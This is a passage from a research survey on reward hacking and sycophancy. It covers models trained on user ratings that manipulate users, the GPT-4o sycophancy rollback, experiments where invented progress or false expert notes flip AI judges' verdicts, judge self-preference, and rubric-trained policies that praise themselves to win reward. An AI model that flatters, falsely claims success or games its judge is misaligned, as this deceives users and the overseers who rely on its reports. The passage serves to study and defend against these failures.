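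In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler manipulation, even though it was given the tool's error message and its instructions said that the user could not see it.

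The therapy and politics filters removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The user's ratings still determine which of the remaining conversations the model is trained to imitate. If two replies pass the filter and the user rates the more manipulative one higher, training favours that one.

### Rating advice after its outcome

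Delaying the rating helps only if the user learns something in the meantime that reveals bad advice. In the advice setting, users could act before giving their later ratings, but the model still learned to steer them towards actions that felt good at first.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose to supply that information through simulation. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, works as follows in an online shop:

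1. The assistant answers a customer's questions about three products. It has a table of their features and prices, which the customer cannot see.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts consequences, simulates what follows. A television might turn out to lack the 8K resolution the customer needed.
4. The customer sees this outcome and then gives the feedback used in training.

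In the training experiments, a language model played the customer and compared its experience in two shops, as raters compare two answers in RLHF.

Under immediate feedback, the rating depends on the customer's own prediction, which the assistant has just influenced. Let z be her state of mind after the conversation, s a possible state of the world, and U(s, z) how well she would fare if s were true and she acted on z. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

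immediate value = Σ_s b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ_s P(s) × U(s, z)

where b(s | z) is the customer's belief after the conversation and P(s) is the world model's belief. The developer leaves the conversation out of the world model's input, so the assistant's words cannot change P. They can affect the hindsight value only through what the customer decides to do.

Suppose a television has a 10% chance of offering 8K, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. An honest assistant tells the customer that the resolution is not listed, and she leaves without buying, for a value of 0. A dishonest assistant tells her that it has 8K, and she becomes 95% confident and buys it. Her immediate rating reflects an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so training rewards the lie. With an accurate world model, the expected hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so training favours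 honesty.

### Simulated customers and human shoppers

The researchers measured true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if she bought something that lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. They trained a Llama-2-7B assistant and used the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as both the customer and the world model. They then repeated the hindsight training using the assistant's own base model to simulate the outcomes.

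| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the model was trained on immediate feedback, customers were very satisfied, but most had bought the wrong product. Hindsight training raised true utility to 0.18, well above the level with immediate feedback but still far from the maximum of 1. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

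For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about price and the feature they needed, and the assistant's answers were written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

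| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The assistants received almost the same ratings at first, but once buyers knew what they had bought, the ratings differed by more than a point on the five-point scale.

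The participants made imaginary purchases and evaluated finished assistants, so their feedback was not used in training. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. Their majority preference matched the simulated customer's in all ten, and their shopping decisions matched in 95% of cases, but ten scenarios is a small sample. The human study had no untrained assistant for comparison. On standard tests of hallucination, however, hindsight training raised the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 0.44 to 0.50, while immediate feedback left it at 0.43.

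### When hindsight is wrong or incomplete

The world model can be independent of the assistant and still be wrong. If it wrongly put the television's chance of having 8K at 60%, the false assurance would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, more than the honest answer. The assistant cannot change the world model's predictions, but it can steer customers towards purchases that the world model overrates, and longer training could teach it to do so. The shopping experiments gave limited scope for this because the outcome depended mostly on whether a product had a particular feature. Predicting whether someone will be happier after changing careers is much harder.

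Some outcomes also take years. Liang and colleagues bound the error from stopping the simulation after N steps, when a discount factor γ makes each step count less than the one before. In a comparison of two policies, the error is at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in their long-run value. If each day counts 1% less than the last, this bound is 73% after thirty days and 2.5% after a year. If each day counts 0.1% less, it is 69% after a year. Simulation avoids the wait but relies on predictions that nobody can check yet.

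A user may also misjudge an outcome she has seen, because she doesn't know what else was possible. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, and the listing for a third, at $584, didn't mention its racks. An assistant trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and it met her requirement, so she couldn't tell from the outcome that she had overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which the customer receives all the relevant information, which real customers rarely get.

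Giving users full information about the outcome would not solve the problem that Carroll and colleagues raised about influenceable users. A person whom a chatbot has encouraged to gamble may look back happily on the evening even knowing how much money they lost.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar but milder problem appeared in a deployed product in 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

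OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

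The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence, which is poorly suited to detecting that a model has learned to please users. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results, users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

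OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Sycophancy can also arise without user feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of fully open models and found that it arose mainly in pre-training and in fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data that found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training on preferences could therefore strengthen a tendency that earlier stages had created.

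After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also began training models to be less sycophantic, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If the same scoring method produced both the reward and these measurements, the measurements could miss forms of flattery that the method did not recognize.

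OpenAI continued to use user feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but not whether those measures affected training. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Later, after users complained that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, with touches such as "Good question". The announcement, quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on the company's community forum, said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI was also still training the router, which decides which model answers each request, on signals including how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

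## Controlled tests of what sways AI judges

Developers who don't want scores to depend on a user's mood or beliefs can have a judge model grade the work instead. But the judge usually reads text that the scored model wrote, such as its final report and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before or between actions). That text may sway a judge much as it sways a user. Comparing the scores of confident and hesitant models won't show how large this effect is, because the confident models may also do better work.

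In a controlled test, researchers take a finished episode, rewrite some of the text the judge will read without changing any action or result, and ask for a new verdict. The work is the same in both versions, so any systematic change in the verdicts comes from the wording. For example, if the invoicing program still prints the wrong due date, a more confident sentence from the coding agent shouldn't turn a fail into a pass.

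A preliminary experiment in *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows why it helps to start from finished episodes. The researchers ran two web-browsing agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks. They told one to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. The agents completed almost the same share of the tasks, but two judge models overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points. However, the instruction to sound confident could also have changed which pages the agent visited, and so which screenshots the judges received.

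### Rewriting an agent's reasoning

For the main experiment, the researchers used 800 recorded episodes from 659 web tasks, such as shopping and booking. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine judge models then read the task, actions, reasoning and screenshots, and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

Two of the five kinds of rewriting changed only the style, making the reasoning sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by claiming progress that had not happened, blaming imaginary faults in the website, or redefining the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

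The researchers used two main measures. The flip rate is the probability that a judge passes the rewritten version of an episode it had failed:

flip rate = P(rewritten version passes | original version failed).

Calculating the flip rate doesn't require knowing whether the agent really succeeded. But the flip rate counts only changes from failure to success, and some borderline verdicts would change after any rewording, so it can be above zero even when the rewording doesn't bias the judge. The other measure is the change in the false positive rate, the share of failed episodes that the judge passes. Changes in opposite directions offset each other in this measure, but calculating it requires knowing which episodes failed.

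For 300 episodes, that information came from an existing benchmark. For the other 500, it came from GPT-5, whose labels matched one human annotator's on all 50 sampled tasks. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores published for two other labelling models imply that one of the two outcomes occurred only two or four times in the sample.

Making the reasoning sound more confident raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 percentage points, while making it sound more careful had less effect. Invented progress had the largest effect on average, adding 20 to 30 points for judges such as GPT-4o. The published rates imply that 360 of the 800 episodes had failed. GPT-4o passed 105 of these with the original reasoning and about 98 more with invented progress.

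| Judge | F1 score with original reasoning | False positive rate with original reasoning | Points added by invented progress | Points added if the judge is warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.5 | 6.4% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.5 | 15.6% | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 29.2% | 27 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 80.6 | 41.9% | 36 | 32 |

The F1 score combines precision (the share of passed episodes that succeeded) with recall (the share of successful episodes that the judge passed). Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had almost the same F1 score, but invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by more than three times as many points as Claude Sonnet 4's. A developer who chose between them by F1 score alone would have missed this difference.

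In one episode, the user wanted a hot spring package starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the mistake and marked the episode as a failure. The same judge passed the episode when the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say it had selected 30 March, even though the record still showed the click on 31 March. In other cases, judges gave credit for a thorough search that never produced the answer, or accepted an invented obstacle as an excuse.

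The difficulty of checking a screenshot, compared with reading a claim, explains only part of this effect. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still added 17.5 points to GPT-4o's false positive rate, compared with 27.3 points with screenshots.

### Warnings, rubrics and rejected successes

The simplest remedy was a warning to base the verdict on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly. As the table shows, this removed more than half of the added false positives for the two most resistant judges but few for Pixtral-12B. The researchers also had judges list the task's key requirements and check the episode against each one. This rubric helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning. Several judges still showed increases of ten points or more under either remedy.

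Using more computation for each verdict helped a little. Without a warning, invented progress raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by nearly 93% in relative terms with a majority vote over 4 verdicts, and by about 84% with a vote over 32. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer also helped, but when the wording was merely confident, the benefit shrank again at the highest reasoning limits.

Strong warnings, or removing the reasoning from what the judge read, cut flip rates by up to 30% to 40% of their original level but also lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The researchers concluded that the judges had mostly become stricter, without getting better at telling real progress from invented progress.

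Leaving out the agent's reasoning lowered recall for many judges, even when that reasoning was honest and unaltered. o4-mini passed 80% of the successful episodes when it could read the reasoning. Its recall fell by about 13 points without it, which means it would reject about a third of those episodes. This is probably because a list of clicks doesn't explain what each click was for. A developer who withholds everything the agent wrote prevents that text from swaying the judge, but also removes evidence that helps the judge recognize good work.

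### What a judge gains from tools

The judges in that experiment could only read the agent's episode. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges improve when they can investigate for themselves. It has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office software. For web research, an agentic judge could search and open pages. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state of the files, database or document so the judge could inspect it.

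Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge that read only the trajectory was a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1. For comparison, a judge that passed everything would score 66.7 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures.

The gain depended on the task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on database tasks, perhaps because a record of database commands already includes their results. Allowing more rounds of tool use also helped, especially when the limit had been low. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5-mini improved from low to medium reasoning but got worse from medium to high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better with explicit reasoning than without it.

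Shi and colleagues tested only two models with tools because of cost, but both improved in all seven groups of tasks. Like the evaluation of Gandalf, the agentic judge that graded banking tasks, the benchmark measured ordinary mistakes. It did not test whether a judge with access to the facts would still rely on them when someone confidently contradicted them.

### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They gave four agentic judges the full trajectory and tools to check the result, for example by running code, querying databases or searching the web. The episodes came from three parts of AJ-Bench, from SWE-bench Verified, and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Test programs and labels supplied with these datasets showed which episodes had really succeeded.

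Each judge first graded an episode three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added one sentence to the judge's instructions, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the episode and was confident about the outcome, and had the judge grade it three more times. The outcome it claimed always contradicted the judge's majority verdict, so it was wrong whenever that verdict was right. No expert had reviewed the episode, and the sentence gave no reasons.

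| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if the note appears only where it is false | Accuracy if the note contradicts every first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate when the note appeared only where it was false. As a summary figure, the paper reports that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Rates on single datasets ranged from 3% to 77%, though the highest came from only 47 episodes.

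Sonnet's low rate partly reflects its results on SWE-bench Verified, which supplied about half the episodes. Sonnet itself had been the agent in those episodes, and the note overturned only 3% of its correct verdicts on them. Without that dataset, its rate was about 20%, still half of Opus's 40%. Brown and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may have been favouring its own work.

### Reaching the right answer and then abandoning it

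In one task, the note led the judge to stop before it found the facts. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table of 12 people and analysed that instead. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When the note said the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 calls and gave it 95.

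More often, though, the Claude judges did the checks, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the episode because the expert had called it a failure. This pattern accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. The two open-weight judges more often invented a reason for the new verdict or stopped investigating too early.

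Three AI models sorted the reversals into these categories, and one of them, Opus, was also one of the judges under study. The percentages also include reversals on questions such as overall quality, for which the researchers had no independent answer. Deference was less dominant on the question of whether the task had succeeded, where it accounted for 46% of harmful reversals across all four judges, and invented evidence or requirements accounted for 33%.

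Reversals were also somewhat more common in longer investigations among the Claude judges, but less common among the open-weight judges. The Claude result doesn't show that investigating made those judges more suggestible, because the researchers did not control how long a judge worked, and difficult episodes may lead to both more checks and weaker convictions.

In further tests, mostly on Sonnet, the wording of the note made a large difference. The researchers used failed episodes and a list of possible errors, and measured the share of previously unmarked errors that Sonnet added after reading the note. Sonnet added 65% of them when the note asserted that the errors were present, and 22% when it flagged the errors but asked the judge to verify them. Notes attributed to an expert had more effect than notes attributed to an earlier AI judge, and "definitely" had more effect than "might".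 But even a mild remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the episode overturned about a tenth of the four judges' correct verdicts.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that judges' verdicts stayed stable when the researchers repeated the question neutrally but often reversed when a follow-up message challenged them, especially one that appealed to authority. Developers often check a judge by running it several times to see whether its verdicts agree, but that wouldn't reveal this weakness.

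### When outside information is wrong

The false note was outside information because the agent had no part in it. Keeping the policy away from evidence prevents the policy from distorting it, but whether the evidence is correct still depends on how someone produced it.

The two faults affect training differently. If false notes arrive at random, they make scores noisier and slow learning, but an agent can't raise its score by provoking them. It can, however, make more false claims in its own reasoning whenever those raise its score.

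Brown and colleagues also varied where the note appeared, using Sonnet as the judge and 138 failed episodes. The wording stayed the same: an expert listed errors the agent had supposedly made. When the note was in the judge's instructions, Sonnet marked 77% of the errors it had previously left unmarked. This fell to 66% when the note was in a user message after the trajectory, and to 43% when it was in a turn attributed to the agent. Scattering the note through 25 of the agent's turns had about the same effect, at 42%.

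Text inside the trajectory therefore had a little over half the effect of the same text in the instructions. That difference is reassuring, but 43% is still a lot for a claim without evidence. This test covered only accusations, whereas an agent trying to raise its score would plant praise. In the main experiment, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where notes of success overturned 36% and notes of failure overturned 21%.

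Because judges give extra weight to instructions, an agent could influence them indirectly. Suppose the invoicing program's owner reads the agent's report, believes it, and tells the judge that she has checked the February invoices. The judge would then take the agent's claim for an outside review. The same could happen when a cheap first-pass judge reads the agent's account and passes its verdict on to a more expensive one. Developers would need to know what a reviewer looked at before treating the review as independent.

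### Should a judge ignore earlier reviews?

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet. The best was a one-line warning telling it that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The warning cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. The 18% without the warning was higher than in the main experiment.

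Making the judge cite specific evidence for each requirement had a much smaller effect, lowering harmful reversals only to 16% and helpful ones to 19%. The researchers knew what the misleading text would look like when they wrote the warning, so it might work less well against misleading text they didn't expect.

Many of the lost corrections were less valuable than they seem. Across the four judges, about a third of helpful reversals came from a new and better check prompted by the note. In one case, the judge found an archived copy of a web page it had earlier failed to open, which showed that the agent's claim about the page was false. In another 29% of helpful reversals, the judge simply accepted a note that happened to be right. In the rest, it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

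The value of the warning depends on how often reviewers are right. The table applies the reversal rates above to 100 episodes, of which the judge alone would grade 75 correctly. It compares a reviewer who always contradicts the judge with one who is right 90% of the time, regardless of whether the judge is right.

| Reviewer | Correct verdicts without the warning | Correct verdicts with the warning |
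|---|---|---|
| Always contradicts the judge | 69.0 | 74.3 |
| Right 90% of the time | 80.4 | 77.3 |

The warning recovers most of the accuracy lost with the first reviewer, but it gives up more than half of what the second reviewer could have added. Brown and colleagues would prefer a judge that accepts an earlier verdict only when its own investigation supports it, but none of their remedies produced one.

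### Judges that favour their own model's output

A judge's verdict can depend on which model it is scoring, even when nothing in the episode is misleading. Developers often use the same model, or a closely related one, as both agent and judge, and many studies have found that judges prefer their own model's output. If so, an agent graded by the same or a related model has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its work.

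Measuring self-preference is difficult because a good model may rate its own answers highly for good reason. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addressed this by comparing a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgments of the same answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a particular test. The judge had to decide from reading alone. They then calculated

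self-preference ratio = (false positive rate on the judge's own output) / (average false positive rate on output from unrelated models).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six of the other nine judges had ratios between 0.8 and 1.4. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so its ratio compares two kinds of fairly rare mistake. On simple writing instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and two of the twelve clearly differed from 1.

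In a test of medical advice, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. The two Llama judges showed no such preference. This test is less reliable than the programming one because its reference verdicts came from a majority vote of five AI models.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) make the largest correction to this literature. They point out that a model comparing a right answer with its own wrong one is judging a question it got wrong, so it may choose badly because it doesn't understand the question, whoever wrote the answers. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it.

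For example, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong answer 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers 42% of the time, which leaves 23 points of self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, it preferred its own wrong answer 21% of the time, and the control, its rate for other models' wrong answers, accounted for all of that. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured remained after this control.

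Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly older and smaller models, and the remaining bias tended to be greater in the larger ones. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by grouping programming answers according to how often all twelve judges misgraded them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. This control is looser than comparing wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty may still explain part of the ratio.

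Other recent results are mixed on whether judges favour their own or related models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's medical answers. Each judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions, and differences in quality did not explain this. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with both human labels and unrelated judges, and also found a preference for related models in most cases. In a test of complaint handling, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four judges favoured their own model family most, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. But *CAREBench* (2026), which measures risks to children, found no strong pattern of this kind among its frontier judges.

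The trigger for the preference is also unclear. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of written answers, which removed clues from writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

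By contrast, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that telling a model it had written an action did not by itself make it more lenient, at least for code and tool use. The model became more lenient when the action appeared in its own earlier turn, and it missed more risky or incorrect actions than when it saw the same actions in a fresh conversation. Developers create these conditions when they let an agent review its own work at the end of an episode.

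Starting the judge in a new conversation avoids that problem, and hiding authorship should help where labels matter. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and most of the benefit came from including accurate judges. The bias was considerably worse when judges compared two answers directly than when they checked one answer against a list.

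### Texts that researchers wrote

Researchers or their models wrote the misleading text in both main experiments. The results show that certain words can change a verdict, but not how often agents produce them. No agent had learned these words from a judge's scores, and a policy in training might find more effective ones or might never try any. The rewriting also covered every step of an episode. An agent that itself invented progress at each step might act on its own false account, and the screenshots could then reveal the fabrication.

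The nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* date from 2024 and 2025, and the web agents they scored could not alter the pages the judges relied on. The experiment didn't test agents that can change both their words and their files, as coding agents can.

Some evidence comes from agents' own unedited claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied episodes in which an agent failed but finished as if it had succeeded. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, it measured how often a judge ranked a real success above a false one, where guessing would score 50%. The best of many combinations of judge and instructions reached only about 65%, even though one combination gave the judge the full correct specification of the task. Removing the agent's closing message didn't solve the problem, so persuasive wording was not the only cause.

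The researchers also compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it had not done the task. The agent had failed in both, but the judges generally rated the honest failures as worse. This held for all 25 combinations in that comparison, and a randomly chosen honest failure got the worse rating about 70% to 82% of the time. The episodes differed in more than their wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the admission as a rewrite would. Even so, a policy trained on those scores would get a higher reward, on average, for falsely claiming success than for admitting failure.

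## Training runs in which a model learns to please its judge

A policy can learn during training to write text that misleads its judge, without anyone supplying the words. Most of the evidence comes from rubric-based reinforcement learning, which developers use for tasks such as health advice and scientific explanation, where no program can check the answer.

### From a rubric to a training signal

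Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, and the judge marks it as met or not met. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, calculate the reward as

R = (Σ_j w_j × g_j) / (sum of the positive weights),

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and g_j is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. One of their prompts comes from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Advice on posture and relieving the strain earns 9 points, advice to text less earns 6, and failing to say which symptoms need professional help costs 5. If these were the only criteria, an answer with posture advice alone would score (9 − 5)/15 = 0.27. Adding a proper warning about numbness and headaches would raise the score to 0.60. So would a sentence claiming that the answer contains such a warning, if the judge believed it.

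Such training commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight or sixteen, and each answer gets

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

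judge score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random noise in the judge's scores averages out over many updates, and a bias that shifts every answer's score equally disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. But if the judge favours something the policy can vary, such as praise for its own answer, training rewards that feature just as it rewards quality.

Bias matters most when the answers in a group are about equally good. Suppose eight answers have the same true quality, and one earns a bonus for praising itself. Without noise, that answer's advantage is about 2.6 whether the bonus is 0.5 points or 0.05, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. Self-praise is also easy to write, while further gains in quality get harder as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays flat or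 falls.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training nobody can observe true quality directly, and a judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell when reward hacking began or what caused it. The researchers built a testbed, CHERRL, and planted a known bias in it. One judge graded each answer against the rubric. A second judge looked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the score if the feature was present. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the sum, while the researchers recorded the two parts separately.

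The researchers planted four biases: towards particular words (such as "empower"), a warm tone with good wishes, a fixed three-part format, and self-praise. For each bias, they did one training run on general instructions and one on health questions. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the average bonus passed one threshold and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed another. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

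| Task and planted bias | Start of hacking (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

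The other two runs (tone on instructions and format on health questions) showed no hacking. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced those features in those tasks and would have needed more training to find them.

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio near 1 means it was about equally common in both. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so rewarding good work initially discouraged it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that training amplifies a keyword when the better answers happen to contain it. The runs also show that a short trial can miss hacking. A developer who stopped at step 300 would have seen hacking in three of these six runs and missed self-praise entirely.

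Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The format bias spread more slowly, probably because the small model had trouble producing the format. When asked for it directly, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference to the speed of the spread.

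Self-praise did the most damage to the model's abilities. Training on health questions without a planted bias raised the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. A general benchmark with an AI judge did not always reveal such damage. The model that learned self-praise while training on instructions dropped from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, but its score on the AI-judged benchmark Arena-Hard barely moved, from 10.3 to 10.5.

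The testbed simplifies real training. Each run had one bias, which gave a fixed and fairly large bonus, and the "clean" score came from another AI judge that had its own biases.

### Dating the start from training logs

A developer with an ordinary judge has no clean score for comparison, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could use the prompts, answers, rubrics and combined scores to find when hacking began. The agent compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut that might explain the difference, measured how often it occurred, and narrowed down the step at which it began to rise sharply.

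The detector was off by an average of 20 steps per run. A general coding agent using the same underlying model was off by 33, and one using Claude Opus by 46. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at sixteen evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six runs, and giving it the scores did not help. It judged each step separately, and an answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless until nearly every answer ends that way.

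The detector was better at identifying when the model changed than what had changed. In the tone run, for example, one version attributed the change to wordiness. All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not measure the detector's false alarm rate on healthy runs.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

*OPD Before RL* used a judge with no planted bias. It compared two ways to prepare small Qwen2.5 models for rubric-based training. In one, a larger model was shown the rubric and told to write example answers that would maximize the score. The small model learned to imitate those answers, then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

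On science questions, the model increasingly wrote about how good its answers were. By step 600, a search for phrases typical of this flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers (75.2%). One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under an extra constraint. The model wrote that its derivation was complete and at least 7,000 words long, and added: "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks. An answer from the model prepared the other way, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

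The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers. They told it not to give credit just because an answer claimed to be correct, and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

| Grading of the same 4,096 answers | Average score |
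|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| Flagged answers regraded | 0.422 |
| Flagged answers regraded and quotations checked | 0.404 |

The unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost an average of 0.57 points each. Most of the drop came from the regrading, before anyone checked the quotations. The judge could apparently recognize missing content when told to look for it. Originally, it had been told to give only a true or false verdict on each criterion, without explanations.

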